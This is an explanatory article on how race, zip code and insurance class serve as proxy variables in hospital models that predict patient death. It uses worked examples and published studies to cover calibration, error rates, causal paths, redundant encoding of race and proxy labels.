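# Race, zip code and insurance class as proxy variables in models that predict patient death

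## Models that predict patient death and the data they use

A clinical risk model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of an outcome. Hospitals use many such models to predict death during the stay, within 30 days or within six months. Age and diagnoses usually contribute most to the prediction, but many models also use the patient's race, zip code or insurance class (the type of payer on the hospital record).

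Take a 62-year-old man who comes into a hospital through the emergency department with pneumonia. Premier (2025), a company whose QualityAdvisor software compares results across hundreds of US facilities, calculates an expected risk of death for patients like him. A patient with no insurance gets a higher score than one with insurance. The score also depends on the average household income in his home zip code, which Premier takes from census data, and a lower income typically raises it. So if someone edits one field on his record, from private insurance to none or from a rich zip code to a poor one, his predicted risk will typically go up, though his pneumonia is the same. (The zip code actually enters twice, because Premier also uses it to work out how far he traveled compared with the hospital's other patients.)

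Premier dropped race from its model in 2023, but other models still include it. The Get With The Guidelines equation for heart failure, which its developers fitted to data on about 40,000 patients from 2005 to 2007, has a separate term for Black race. Kumar and Rose (2026) note in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* that the equation is still in use, and that it predicts a lower risk of dying in the hospital for a Black patient than for an otherwise identical patient who is not Black.

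A payer code is a proxy variable. It does not itself cause death, but it predicts death because it is associated with something the model does not observe. Premier's explanation is that insured people are more likely to get preventive care and to seek help early. That may well be true on average but false for a particular patient with pneumonia. Whether the resulting error harms that patient depends on how the hospital uses the prediction.

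### From old records to a probability

To build a model that predicts death, developers use records of patients whose outcomes they already know. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained an intensive care model on 17,883 stays, of which 2,152 (12.0%) ended in death, and tested it on another 4,400. The inputs were diagnoses, demographic fields and measurements that change during the stay.

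Premier counts a patient's other illnesses only if they were present on admission, because a complication that develops in the hospital may result from the care Premier is trying to judge.

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and researchers have to define it even when that outcome is death. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), which uses an older version of the Boston database, counts any entry in the time-of-death field as a death. For their Stanford patients, Kumar and Rose instead looked for a death date within the dates of the hospitalization. Premier leaves out patients who transfer to another acute care hospital. A patient who dies at home three days after discharge counts as a death under a 30-day label but not under an in-hospital one. If insurance affects where people spend their last days, an in-hospital label will partly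 reflect that effect.

Training means choosing the model's internal numbers so that its probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. In logistic regression, which Premier uses for mortality, each input x has a weight b, and the weighted inputs add up to the logarithm of the odds of death:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of death. Suppose the man with pneumonia has a risk of 4.1% with private insurance (a log-odds of −3.15), and that having no insurance adds a weight of 0.25; both the risk and the weight are invented for this example. Without insurance, his log-odds are −2.90 and his risk is 5.2%. Premier fits a separate set of weights for each of 517 disease groups, so the same change of payer can shift the log-odds of a pneumonia patient and a stroke patient by different amounts.

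Kumar and Rose cite a review which found that, for yes-or-no predictions like these, clinics have most often used logistic regression and random forests (which average the results of many decision trees). Noman and colleagues used a neural network built for sequences. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) uses large language models, which take information from the first day of intensive care and return a probability of death along with a chain of reasoning. Models other than logistic regression generally have no single weight for "no insurance", which is one reason researchers use attribution methods such as SHAP.

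According to Premier, a 4.1% risk of death means that about 4 of 100 patients with exactly the same characteristics would die, and nobody can tell from the model which 4.

Hospitals often act on a predicted probability by setting a threshold and flagging every patient whose risk is at or above it. Noman and colleagues evaluated their model at a threshold of 0.5. A hospital can instead rank patients by risk and flag only those at the top. Manz and colleagues (2020), whose work appears in the scoping review *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations*, let cancer clinicians view up to six of the coming week's patients, those with the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days. Because the list has only six places, anything that raises one patient's score can push another patient off it.

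### Who gains and who loses from a high score

In intensive care, a high score can bring a doctor to the bedside sooner, which puts patients at a disadvantage if the model scores them too low. But the same score may also come up when doctors and family discuss whether to stop treatment, and in that case a patient can be harmed by a score that is too high.

In triage, too, a higher risk of death can raise or lower a patient's priority. It normally moves a patient up the queue in an emergency department, but it moves the patient down in a disaster when a hospital reserves its last ventilators for the people most likely to survive.

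A high score most clearly helps patients when it leads to palliative care, which aims at comfort and at treatment that fits the patient's goals. Cancer clinicians overestimate life expectancy for up to 70% of their patients, according to *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data, Patient-Reported Outcomes*. Programs that act on predicted mortality lead to more conversations about serious illness and more palliative referrals, but a dying patient with a low score may never have such a conversation.

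When a risk score is used to compare hospitals, it doesn't directly affect the patient's care. Premier adds up the predicted risks of a hospital's patients to get an expected death rate and compares the observed rate with it, so higher scores make the hospital look better. In one of Premier's examples, 3.2% of a physician's heart failure patients died, compared with an expected 2.6%. If more of those patients had been uninsured, the expected rate would probably have been higher and the same deaths would have looked better.

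Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, bases some hospital payments on this kind of comparison, using its own model rather than Premier's. It withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base operating payments and returns the money as incentives (Quality Reporting Center, 2025). For October 2026 through September 2027, 30-day death rates for five conditions and procedures are in a domain that makes up 25% of a hospital's score. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) lists an achievement threshold of 88.8% survival for heart failure and a benchmark of 91.3%, only 2.5 percentage points higher.

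### Measuring a model's errors on 100 patients

Imagine a model that sorts 100 patients into three levels of risk. Some time later, the hospital counts the deaths.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 |

**Calibration** is agreement between predicted and observed risk. This model's predictions match the observed risk exactly in every row. For example, 6 of the 20 patients with a predicted risk of 30% died.

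The two error rates depend on a threshold. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or above, it flags 20 people, including 6 of the 10 who died. The **false negative rate** is the share of patients who died whom the hospital did not flag, here 4 of 10, or 40%. The **false positive rate** is the share of survivors whom it did flag, here 14 of 90, or about 16%. Lowering the threshold to 10% cuts the false negative rate to 10% but raises the false positive rate to 46%.

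**AUROC**, also called the c-statistic or AUC in many medical papers, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The patient who died had the higher score in 603 of them and the same score in 214, so the AUROC is (603 + 107) / 900, or 0.79. Ranking patients at random would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

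At a threshold of 50%, the model flags nobody and misses every death, but its AUROC is still 0.79, its calibration is still perfect, and it classifies 90 in 100 patients correctly.

When Noman and colleagues tried reweighting on real data, which makes some training records count more than others, accuracy and AUROC still looked good and false positives nearly vanished. But across ethnic groups, the reweighted model typically identified only about 15% to 45% of deaths, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods they tried.

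Kumar and Rose report that later studies of the heart failure equation found an AUROC of around 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.880 for two versions of an intensive care model on 5,000 patients. Subgroup figures are less reliable because their precision depends on the number of deaths. Only 28 Black patients and 10 Hispanic patients in that sample died, so a few different outcomes could noticeably change either group's figure.

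A model can miss more deaths in some racial and insurance groups even when its AUROC is similar across them. In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues tested a model meant to trigger palliative care consultations on 41,327 patients admitted to three urban hospitals in 2017. They found no consistent differences between groups in AUROC or calibration. But the false negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for non-Hispanic white patients, and the pattern was similar for Hispanic patients, patients with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and those in poorer zip codes. Accuracy was nevertheless 5.1 percentage points higher for Black patients, because the model raised fewer false alarms about them.

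The researchers suspect that age explains part of this. Younger age had the second-largest effect in the model, and the Black patients were younger on average. If so, a model can miss more deaths in one racial group even when race is not an input. The study covered one health system for one year and measured predictions, not whether patients went without a consultation.

### How race, zip code and insurance class get into the record

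All three fields usually come from the registration desk. A clerk or an online form collects the patient's address, which includes the zip code, and proof of insurance, which identifies the payer. Race may come from the patient, a relative or a clerk's guess, and the record often doesn't show which. Hospitals need much of this information for billing, and many researchers get it from the bills. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists patient demographics, diagnoses, "expected payer" and discharge disposition among the items typically found on a billing record. The categories are coarse and vary between datasets. The older Boston data in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* combine race and ethnicity in a single field and have five insurance classes: Medicare, private, Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes), other government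 coverage and self-pay. Noman and colleagues had only three classes: Medicaid, Medicare and "Other", so privately insured and uninsured patients could be in the same class.

### Differences in US death rates

Race, zip code and insurance class predict death partly because death rates in the United States differ widely between groups. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional age-adjusted death rates for 2025: 869.0 per 100,000 among Black people, 724.2 among white people, 500.7 among Hispanic people and 366.6 among Asian people. The rate among Black people was 20% higher than the rate among white people.

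The ranking of racial groups by death rate depends on how accurately race is recorded. Death certificates often misrecord American Indian and Alaska Native people as belonging to another group. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in its final figures for 2024, which raises the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native men from 908.1 to 1,213.0 deaths per 100,000. The correction moves their rate from below that of Black men (1,094.9) to above it.

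A national death rate also differs from the risk that a hospital model predicts. Black Americans have the highest death rate from heart failure, yet the heart failure equation lowers their predicted risk. The two can both be accurate for the populations they cover, because the equation includes only hospitalized patients and counts only deaths before discharge.

*Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that enrolling everyone in Medicaid could close about 5% to 20% of the mortality gap between the highest-income and lowest-income fifths of Americans. On this estimate, coverage saves lives, but most of the gap has other causes. The payer field in a patient's record can reflect some of those causes as well as coverage itself.

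## What makes a variable a proxy

To make the idea of a proxy exact, write X for the input, U for the associated information that the model does not observe, and Y for death. X is a pure proxy for U if two conditions hold:

- P(Y | X) differs between values of X, so X on its own helps to predict death.
- P(Y | U, X) = P(Y | U), so X is no further help to anyone who already knows U.

Few inputs are pure proxies. Insurance stands in for income, for example, but it also pays for medicines, so it would probably still help predict death if hospitals recorded every patient's income.

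"Proxy" also has two other meanings. A zip code can be a proxy for race, meaning that someone could guess a patient's race from it, whether or not it helps predict death. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the outcome that matters, as when developers train a model on the cost of care because nobody has measured the need for it. These problems have different remedies. A hospital can deal with an unmeasured cause by measuring it, but adding inputs will not fix a model that learned to predict the wrong outcome.

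### A zip code in place of delayed care

Suppose some patients get care late and the record doesn't show which ones. Of those who get care late, 20% die, compared with 8% of the rest. Care is late for 60% of patients in zip A and 20% in zip B. With 1,000 patients from each zip code, these invented rates give the following numbers of deaths.

| Group | Patients | Died | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip A, delayed | 600 | 120 | 20% |
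| Zip A, prompt | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| Zip A, all | 1,000 | 152 | 15.2% |
| Zip B, delayed | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Zip B, prompt | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Zip B, all | 1,000 | 104 | 10.4% |

If zip code is the only input, a model's best prediction is 15.2% for everyone in A and 10.4% for everyone in B. In both places, the risk is 20% for a delayed patient and 8% for a prompt one. Once the model also has a field for delay, zip code adds no information, and a logistic regression would give it a weight of zero.

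Without that field, a promptly treated patient from A gets a prediction of 15.2% when the true risk is 8%. A delayed patient from B gets 10.4% when the true risk is 20%. A calibration check by zip code would not reveal either error, because the errors cancel within each zip code.

The differences between the models matter as soon as the hospital acts on the scores. With a threshold of 15%, the zip code model flags all 1,000 patients from A and nobody from B, and it identifies 152 of the 256 patients who die. A model that uses delay flags 800 patients, 200 of them from B, and identifies 160 of those who die.

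The relationship between zip code and delay can also change. If a clinic opens in A and the share of delayed patients falls to 20%, the true risk there falls to 10.4%, but the zip code model keeps predicting 15.2% until someone retrains it. The model that uses delay would still be right without retraining.

Real records are usually somewhere in between. A nurse may have noted how long the symptoms lasted for only some patients, in which case the zip code keeps part of its weight.

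### Causal paths from race to death

A model can predict death from associations alone, but a hospital that wants to prevent deaths needs to know what causes them. One possible path is:

race → insurance → treatment → death

Race affects people's jobs and incomes, and therefore their insurance. Insurance affects which treatment they get, and treatment affects whether they die. Insurance is a **mediator** because it carries an effect of race on to the outcome. If this were the only path, race would get no weight in a model that included insurance, and neither race nor insurance would get any weight in a model that recorded treatment fully. But race would still affect who dies. An estimate of the whole effect of race should therefore not hold insurance constant, since that removes the part of the effect that runs through insurance.

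A **confounder** is a cause of both the input and the outcome. Age confounds the relationship between insurance and death, because most Americans get Medicare at 65 and older people are more likely to die. A model without age would give Medicare a large weight, even though enrolling in Medicare doesn't suddenly raise anyone's risk of death. To estimate Medicare's own effect on that risk, a researcher has to hold age constant.

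*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) shows how much age can matter when comparing insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the Medicare radiographs but only 28% of the Medicaid ones. Within hospitals, false positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of 117 models. When the comparison also held age band constant, that number fell to 18. Some of the drop probably comes from splitting the patients into smaller groups, which makes any difference harder to detect. The median gap fell only from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected from chance alone rose from 0.020 to 0.054.

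A **mere correlate** has no effect on the outcome. Suppose people with low incomes live in zip A because rents are cheap there, and they delay care because they can't afford to miss work. Income is then the confounder and zip code is a mere correlate, so moving from A to B wouldn't change a patient's risk. But if people in A delay care because the nearest clinic is an hour away, zip code is a cause, and either moving or opening a clinic nearby would lower their risk.

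The table of deaths above would look the same in both cases. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so researchers usually can't identify the right one without experiments or outside knowledge. *Machine Learning in Population and Public Health* (Mhasawade, Zhao and Chunara, 2020) gives an example from heart disease. In simple comparisons, more education goes with lower risk on every factor, including weight, cholesterol, smoking and depression. But a study that used differences between states' compulsory schooling laws found that more education did not improve weight or cholesterol.

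Race is harder to place on a diagram like this because it combines several causes. Mhasawade and colleagues break it down into parents' genetics, family culture, how other people react to someone's appearance, and economic conditions early and late in life. Researchers often haven't measured these, so they use race instead. For example, the standard equation for estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, included race on the grounds that Black patients have more muscle mass on average. Race turned out to be a poor measure of muscle mass, and the adjustment delayed treatment for Black patients. Several US hospitals have since dropped it.

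### Inputs that reveal race

A model can produce different scores for Black and white patients without having race as an input. Suppose that zip A has 700 Black and 300 white patients, that zip B has 100 Black and 900 white patients, and that within each zip code delays are equally common in both groups. The model that uses only zip code then gives Black patients an average risk of 14.6% and white patients 11.6%. Those averages are correct, and the errors are in the predictions for individuals. Here the zip code stands in for delay and also carries information about race. If both zip codes had the same racial mix, zip code would still stand in for delay but would carry no information about race.

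A US address often makes it easy to predict a person's race fairly accurately (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*). Researchers measuring racial disparities in data without a race field estimate race from each person's address and surname. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports that the census surname list used in the usual method leaves out about 10% of the population, and it uses neural networks to estimate race for people with the missing names.

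Medical data can reveal race even without names and addresses. **Redundant encoding** means that the remaining inputs contain information about a variable that was removed. Several weak clues can be enough. Say 10% of a hospital's patients are Black, and three details in the record are each twice as common among Black patients as among others. If the details occur independently within each group, having all three raises the odds that a patient is Black from 1:9 to 8:9, or from a probability of 10% to 47%. A neural network can combine hundreds of such details.

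Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) used this deliberately in *RIDDLE* to fill in missing race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories. In *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2024) tested whether this also happens inside a model that predicts death. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict in-hospital death for intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. The only inputs were time series, meaning values that staff record repeatedly during a stay. The networks had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.890.

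The researchers then trained a second model to predict race from the values each network computes internally before making its prediction. Its AUROC was between 0.798 and 0.810, not far below the 0.833 they got directly from the time series. When they applied the same models to another database, eICU, without retraining, the AUROC for race was still 0.746 to 0.767. So the networks kept most of the information about race, even though they never received it as an input and were trained only to predict death.

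Some of the information about race in vital signs comes from the equipment that measures them. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, compared 844 Black and 844 white intensive care patients from eICU, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Models using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.74. The most informative measurement was oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the finger. Skin color affects its readings. A model with pulse oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate reached 0.72. Replacing the oximeter readings with oxygen measured through a line in an artery lowered that to 0.60. How often staff took the measurements was only weakly predictive of race (0.57). Among patients with heart failure, the models performed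 at or near chance.

Images carry similar information. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which models identified race from chest X-rays when clinicians could not, even from only a count of the pixels in each shade of gray, with the anatomy removed. In the largest recent study, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients in New York. The AUROC for race averaged 0.662 over 25 organs, much lower than in the intensive care data. It ranged from 0.526 for the pancreas, which is close to guessing, to 0.793 for skin. For skin it was still 0.728 when they grouped the training cases by diagnosis, so differences in disease don't seem to fully explain the result.

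Chest X-rays can also reveal something about a patient's insurance class. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) predicted whether patients had public or private insurance with AUROCs of about 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. They used only patients under 65 whose X-rays showed no disease, according to the 2025 version of the paper. Predictions from age, race and sex together reached an AUROC of at most 0.59. Blacking out any one of nine squares of the image made little difference, so the signal isn't confined to one area. The researchers suggest that the networks may be picking up differences in equipment or in how patients reach the hospital. Another possibility is that the patients differ physically. The public group includes people on Medicare, and Americans under 65 generally qualify for Medicare because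 of a disability or kidney failure, which could affect an X-ray that a radiologist would call normal.

All of this shows that the information is available to a model, but Chen, Verma and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean a given model uses it. Liao and Voldman found that adding race, sex, age and 15 other diagnoses and traits to a model of organ failure didn't reduce its error. The time series may already have contained whatever was useful in those variables, or the variables may be irrelevant to organ failure.

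Removing demographic information and seeing what changes gives more direct evidence. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased from chest X-ray data whatever a linear model could use to identify sex, race or age. Afterwards, the rate at which the model misclassified sick patients as healthy differed less between age groups. At least for age, then, the model's errors had depended partly on demographic information.

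### When the label is the proxy

The standard example of a proxy label comes from programs that US health systems use to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and primary care appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

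The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The tool was trained to predict cost, and Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at any given score.

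The reason is that $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain this, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between doctors and patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

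The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in their labels. None of them used race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

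| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and patients with many conditions, so ordinary measures of accuracy wouldn't have shown that the choice of label mattered. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from one label to another. Doctors' judgment made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

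The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, though, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the record. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, show the problem with diabetes. An estimated 29% of Americans who have diabetes and no insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of both groups really had diabetes, the records would show 8.4% of insured people and 7.1% of uninsured people with the disease, and a model trained on those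 records would learn that being uninsured lowers the risk. (In Premier's model, where the label is death, being uninsured raises it.)

Mikhaeil and colleagues tested this on a national survey that also measured blood sugar, so they knew who actually had diabetes. Adding insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses made its predictions of actual diabetes worse. They got much better predictions by assuming that uninsured people have to be sicker before anyone diagnoses them. But they had to take the size of that correction from other research, because they couldn't tell from the diagnoses alone how many cases were missing.

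### Whether death is a clean label

A model learns from a particular record of deaths, and whether a death gets into that record can depend on where and when it happened. Predicting death may therefore not avoid these problems, even though a patient doesn't need good insurance for their death to be recorded.

In-hospital death is the most common example. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 privately insured patients and 1,000 uninsured patients, and 100 in each group die within 30 days. Forty of the dying patients with private insurance leave for hospice, which cares for people near the end of life at home or in a special facility. Only 10 of the dying uninsured patients do, because nobody will pay for it. If the rest die in the hospital, an in-hospital label records 60 deaths in the insured group and 90 in the uninsured group. A model trained on this label would predict a 50% higher risk of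 death for uninsured patients, although the same number died in each group. If the hospital used these scores to offer palliative care, insured patients would rank below uninsured patients who were just as close to death.

Transfers can have a similar effect. A patient who moves to a larger hospital and dies there the next day counts as a survivor at the first hospital. If hospitals transfer patients with some kinds of insurance more quickly, the label will vary with insurance. Leaving transferred patients out, as Premier does, avoids counting them as survivors, but if the sickest insured patients are the ones who transfer, the insured patients who remain in the data will look healthier than insured patients in general.

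A 30-day or six-month label includes deaths in hospice and at other hospitals if someone records them. A hospital doesn't automatically find out when a former patient dies at home or in another state. Researchers can match patients to a death registry, but a patient whose name or date of birth doesn't match will usually count as alive. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 100 deaths, and matching misses 2 deaths in one group and 15 in the other. The recorded risks are then 9.8% and 8.5%, and the model will underestimate the risk of the group with worse records. Testing the model on more data from the same source won't reveal the error, just as checking the care management tool against costs didn't reveal that Black patients were sicker.

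Even a complete record of deaths may not measure how sick patients were when they arrived at the hospital, because whether a patient dies also depends on treatment. If uninsured patients in the training data died more often because they got worse care, the model will predict more deaths among uninsured patients. That prediction may be accurate and may help a doctor decide whom to check on first. But if the hospital uses it to measure how sick patients are on arrival, it will mistake the effects of poor care for illness.

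## What race, zip code and insurance class tell a model

A model learns from whatever someone entered in the record, so errors in the inputs matter as well as errors in the label. Staff may enter the wrong race. The zip code is usually right, but it describes a place rather than a person. An insurance class that is correct on the day of admission can be out of date by the end of the week.

### How accurately hospitals record race

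Researchers usually treat the patient's own answer as the correct one, but hospitals don't always ask. Some clerks decide from a patient's last name or appearance, according to *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (2025). *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (2026) describes how staff undercount some groups, overcount others and use the category "other" too often where the rules for collecting race are loose. It cites a comparison in which hospital records were correct for only 70.9% of the patients who called themselves Black and 83.8% of those who called themselves Hispanic. Of the patients who did not call themselves Black, 98.8% had records that also did not list them as Black.

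Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are Black, and that 15% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. With those error rates, the records would list about 151 patients as Black, and the other group would include 58 misclassified Black patients. The recorded death rates would be 14.7% and 10.3%, so the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to about 4.4.

That calculation assumes mistakes have nothing to do with how sick a patient is. If a hospital's clerks can't ask patients who arrive unconscious about their race, the "unknown" category will contain unusually many people who are about to die. A model could then learn that a missing race entry predicts death, which would be true in that hospital but might be false in one where relatives fill in the form.

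The errors are worse for smaller groups. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* reports that when patients had stayed in two different hospitals, both hospitals usually agreed on who was white and who was Black, but agreement was very low for every other category. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (2025) describes a survey of 561 patients at Children's Mercy in Kansas City, of whom 42 were American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or in combination with another group. The hospital's records showed 6. Most of the difference came from children with more than one race or ethnicity, who made up 26.8% of the survey but 11.6% of the records. A developer using data like these to check a model's errors among American Indian patients would miss most of those patients.

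*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (2024) compared the race in children's records with what 4,333 parents reported. In one of three health systems, as many as 1 in 5 children had the wrong race in their record, and in the other two as many as 1 in 9 did. Race was missing for 2% to 10% of children.

A patient's recorded race or ethnicity can also be consistent without being accurate, because a clerk's wrong guess may stay on file until someone corrects it. The record changed between visits for only 1.7% of 403,587 adults who visited an emergency department at least twice, and for 7.0% of children (*Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, 2024).

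### What a patient's race may reflect

Race is a social category, so even an accurate entry for it isn't a biological measurement. Ancestry describes where a person's forebears lived, and researchers can estimate it from DNA. A woman who moved from Ethiopia last year and a man whose family has lived in Georgia for two centuries may both answer "Black", although they differ in ancestry and in the schools, jobs and hospitals they have known. If a particular gene matters to a prediction, a test for that gene is much better than either person's answer on a form.

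Race probably helps a model predict death mainly because it is a proxy for living conditions. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) cites an analysis of 48,170 participants in a national health survey. Premature mortality was 60% higher among Black participants than among white participants, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for income, food security, education and other social factors. These factors are mediators, so the result suggests that race affected premature mortality through them.

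The weight a model gives to race depends on what else is in the model, and it can even change sign. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of 47 prostate cancer studies. Black patients were more likely than white patients to die of the cancer in studies that took little account of social conditions, but less likely in studies that took more account of them.

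The weight a model puts on race can mislead doctors. Older heart failure scores, for example, give Black patients a lower risk. In MDedge's *Adding social determinants of health to AI models boosts HF risk prediction*, Ambarish Pandey of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center worries that these patients may then miss treatments that doctors choose based on risk.

A group's lower weight can reflect who gets admitted rather than milder disease in the group. Suppose two groups each send 100 patients with severe heart failure to the hospital, and 10 from each group die there. The group with good outpatient care also sends 100 milder cases, of whom 1 dies. The group with poor outpatient care sends 300 milder cases, of whom 3 die. The in-hospital risk is 5.5% for the group with good care (11 of 200) and about 3.3% for the group with poor care (13 of 400), even though more people died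 in the second group. Unless the model has good measures of severity, it will assign a lower risk to people who had worse care. It is hard to tell from the older heart failure scores alone whether this happened in them.

### Zip codes and area indices

Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues point out in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms* that the Postal Service designed zip codes to deliver mail, not to group similar households. The Census Bureau divides the country into tracts, which vary less in population than counties, and divides the tracts into block groups of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. A five-digit zip code often overlaps several tracts, so researchers need a conversion table or a more precise address to match a patient to census data.

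A zip code can carry information about several causes of death, including income and distance from medical care. *Impact of social determinants of health on sepsis outcomes* (Nyelele, Estela and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients at one US hospital who died of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, lived an average of 4.14 miles from urgent care, compared with 3.24 miles for survivors. The extra 0.9 miles is only a few minutes by car, so distance may be a proxy for something else, such as living outside town or not having a car.

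Pollution also varies by address. *Identifying Potential Factors Associated With Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Outcomes* (2024) used nine-digit zip codes to place 28,943 Florida patients in their block groups. The Black patients lived in places with more nitrogen dioxide, fine particles and deprivation than the white patients did. But the researchers had to use data from larger areas for some measures, such as the food environment, which they measured by the percentage of students in the whole county who were eligible for reduced-price lunches.

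People also tend to use hospitals near their homes, so a zip code in a national dataset can reflect differences in hospital quality. A model trained on that data will make the same adjustment for a zip code even when an ambulance takes someone who lives there to a better hospital. In data from a single hospital, every patient gets care in the same place, so the weight on a zip code must reflect something else.

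Developers often replace each zip code with a score rather than give a model thousands of codes. The **area deprivation index** combines 17 measures of poverty, housing, education and employment. Foryciarz and colleagues note that another index, the social vulnerability index, was made for planning disaster relief, and that most of these indices leave out structural racism. They recommend first diagramming what causes the outcome, then looking for an index that covers the missing causes. PREVENT, a set of equations for heart disease risk, already includes a deprivation index based on zip codes, according to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*.

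An area-based index gives everyone in a neighborhood the same score, whatever their own income or education. *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such scores match individual circumstances by linking the records of more than 2.8 million primary care patients to their own answers in a Census Bureau survey. The correlations between the area indices and individual education, poverty and occupation ranged from 0.11 to 0.33. Squaring the highest correlation gives about 0.11, so even the best index accounted for only about 11% of the variation in any individual measure.

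The individual measures of education and poverty also predicted death better than any area index. But for high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, the area indices generally did better. So an index measures more than a person's income. Living in a poor neighborhood may itself affect health, or the index may reflect years of hardship that one survey answer about income doesn't capture.

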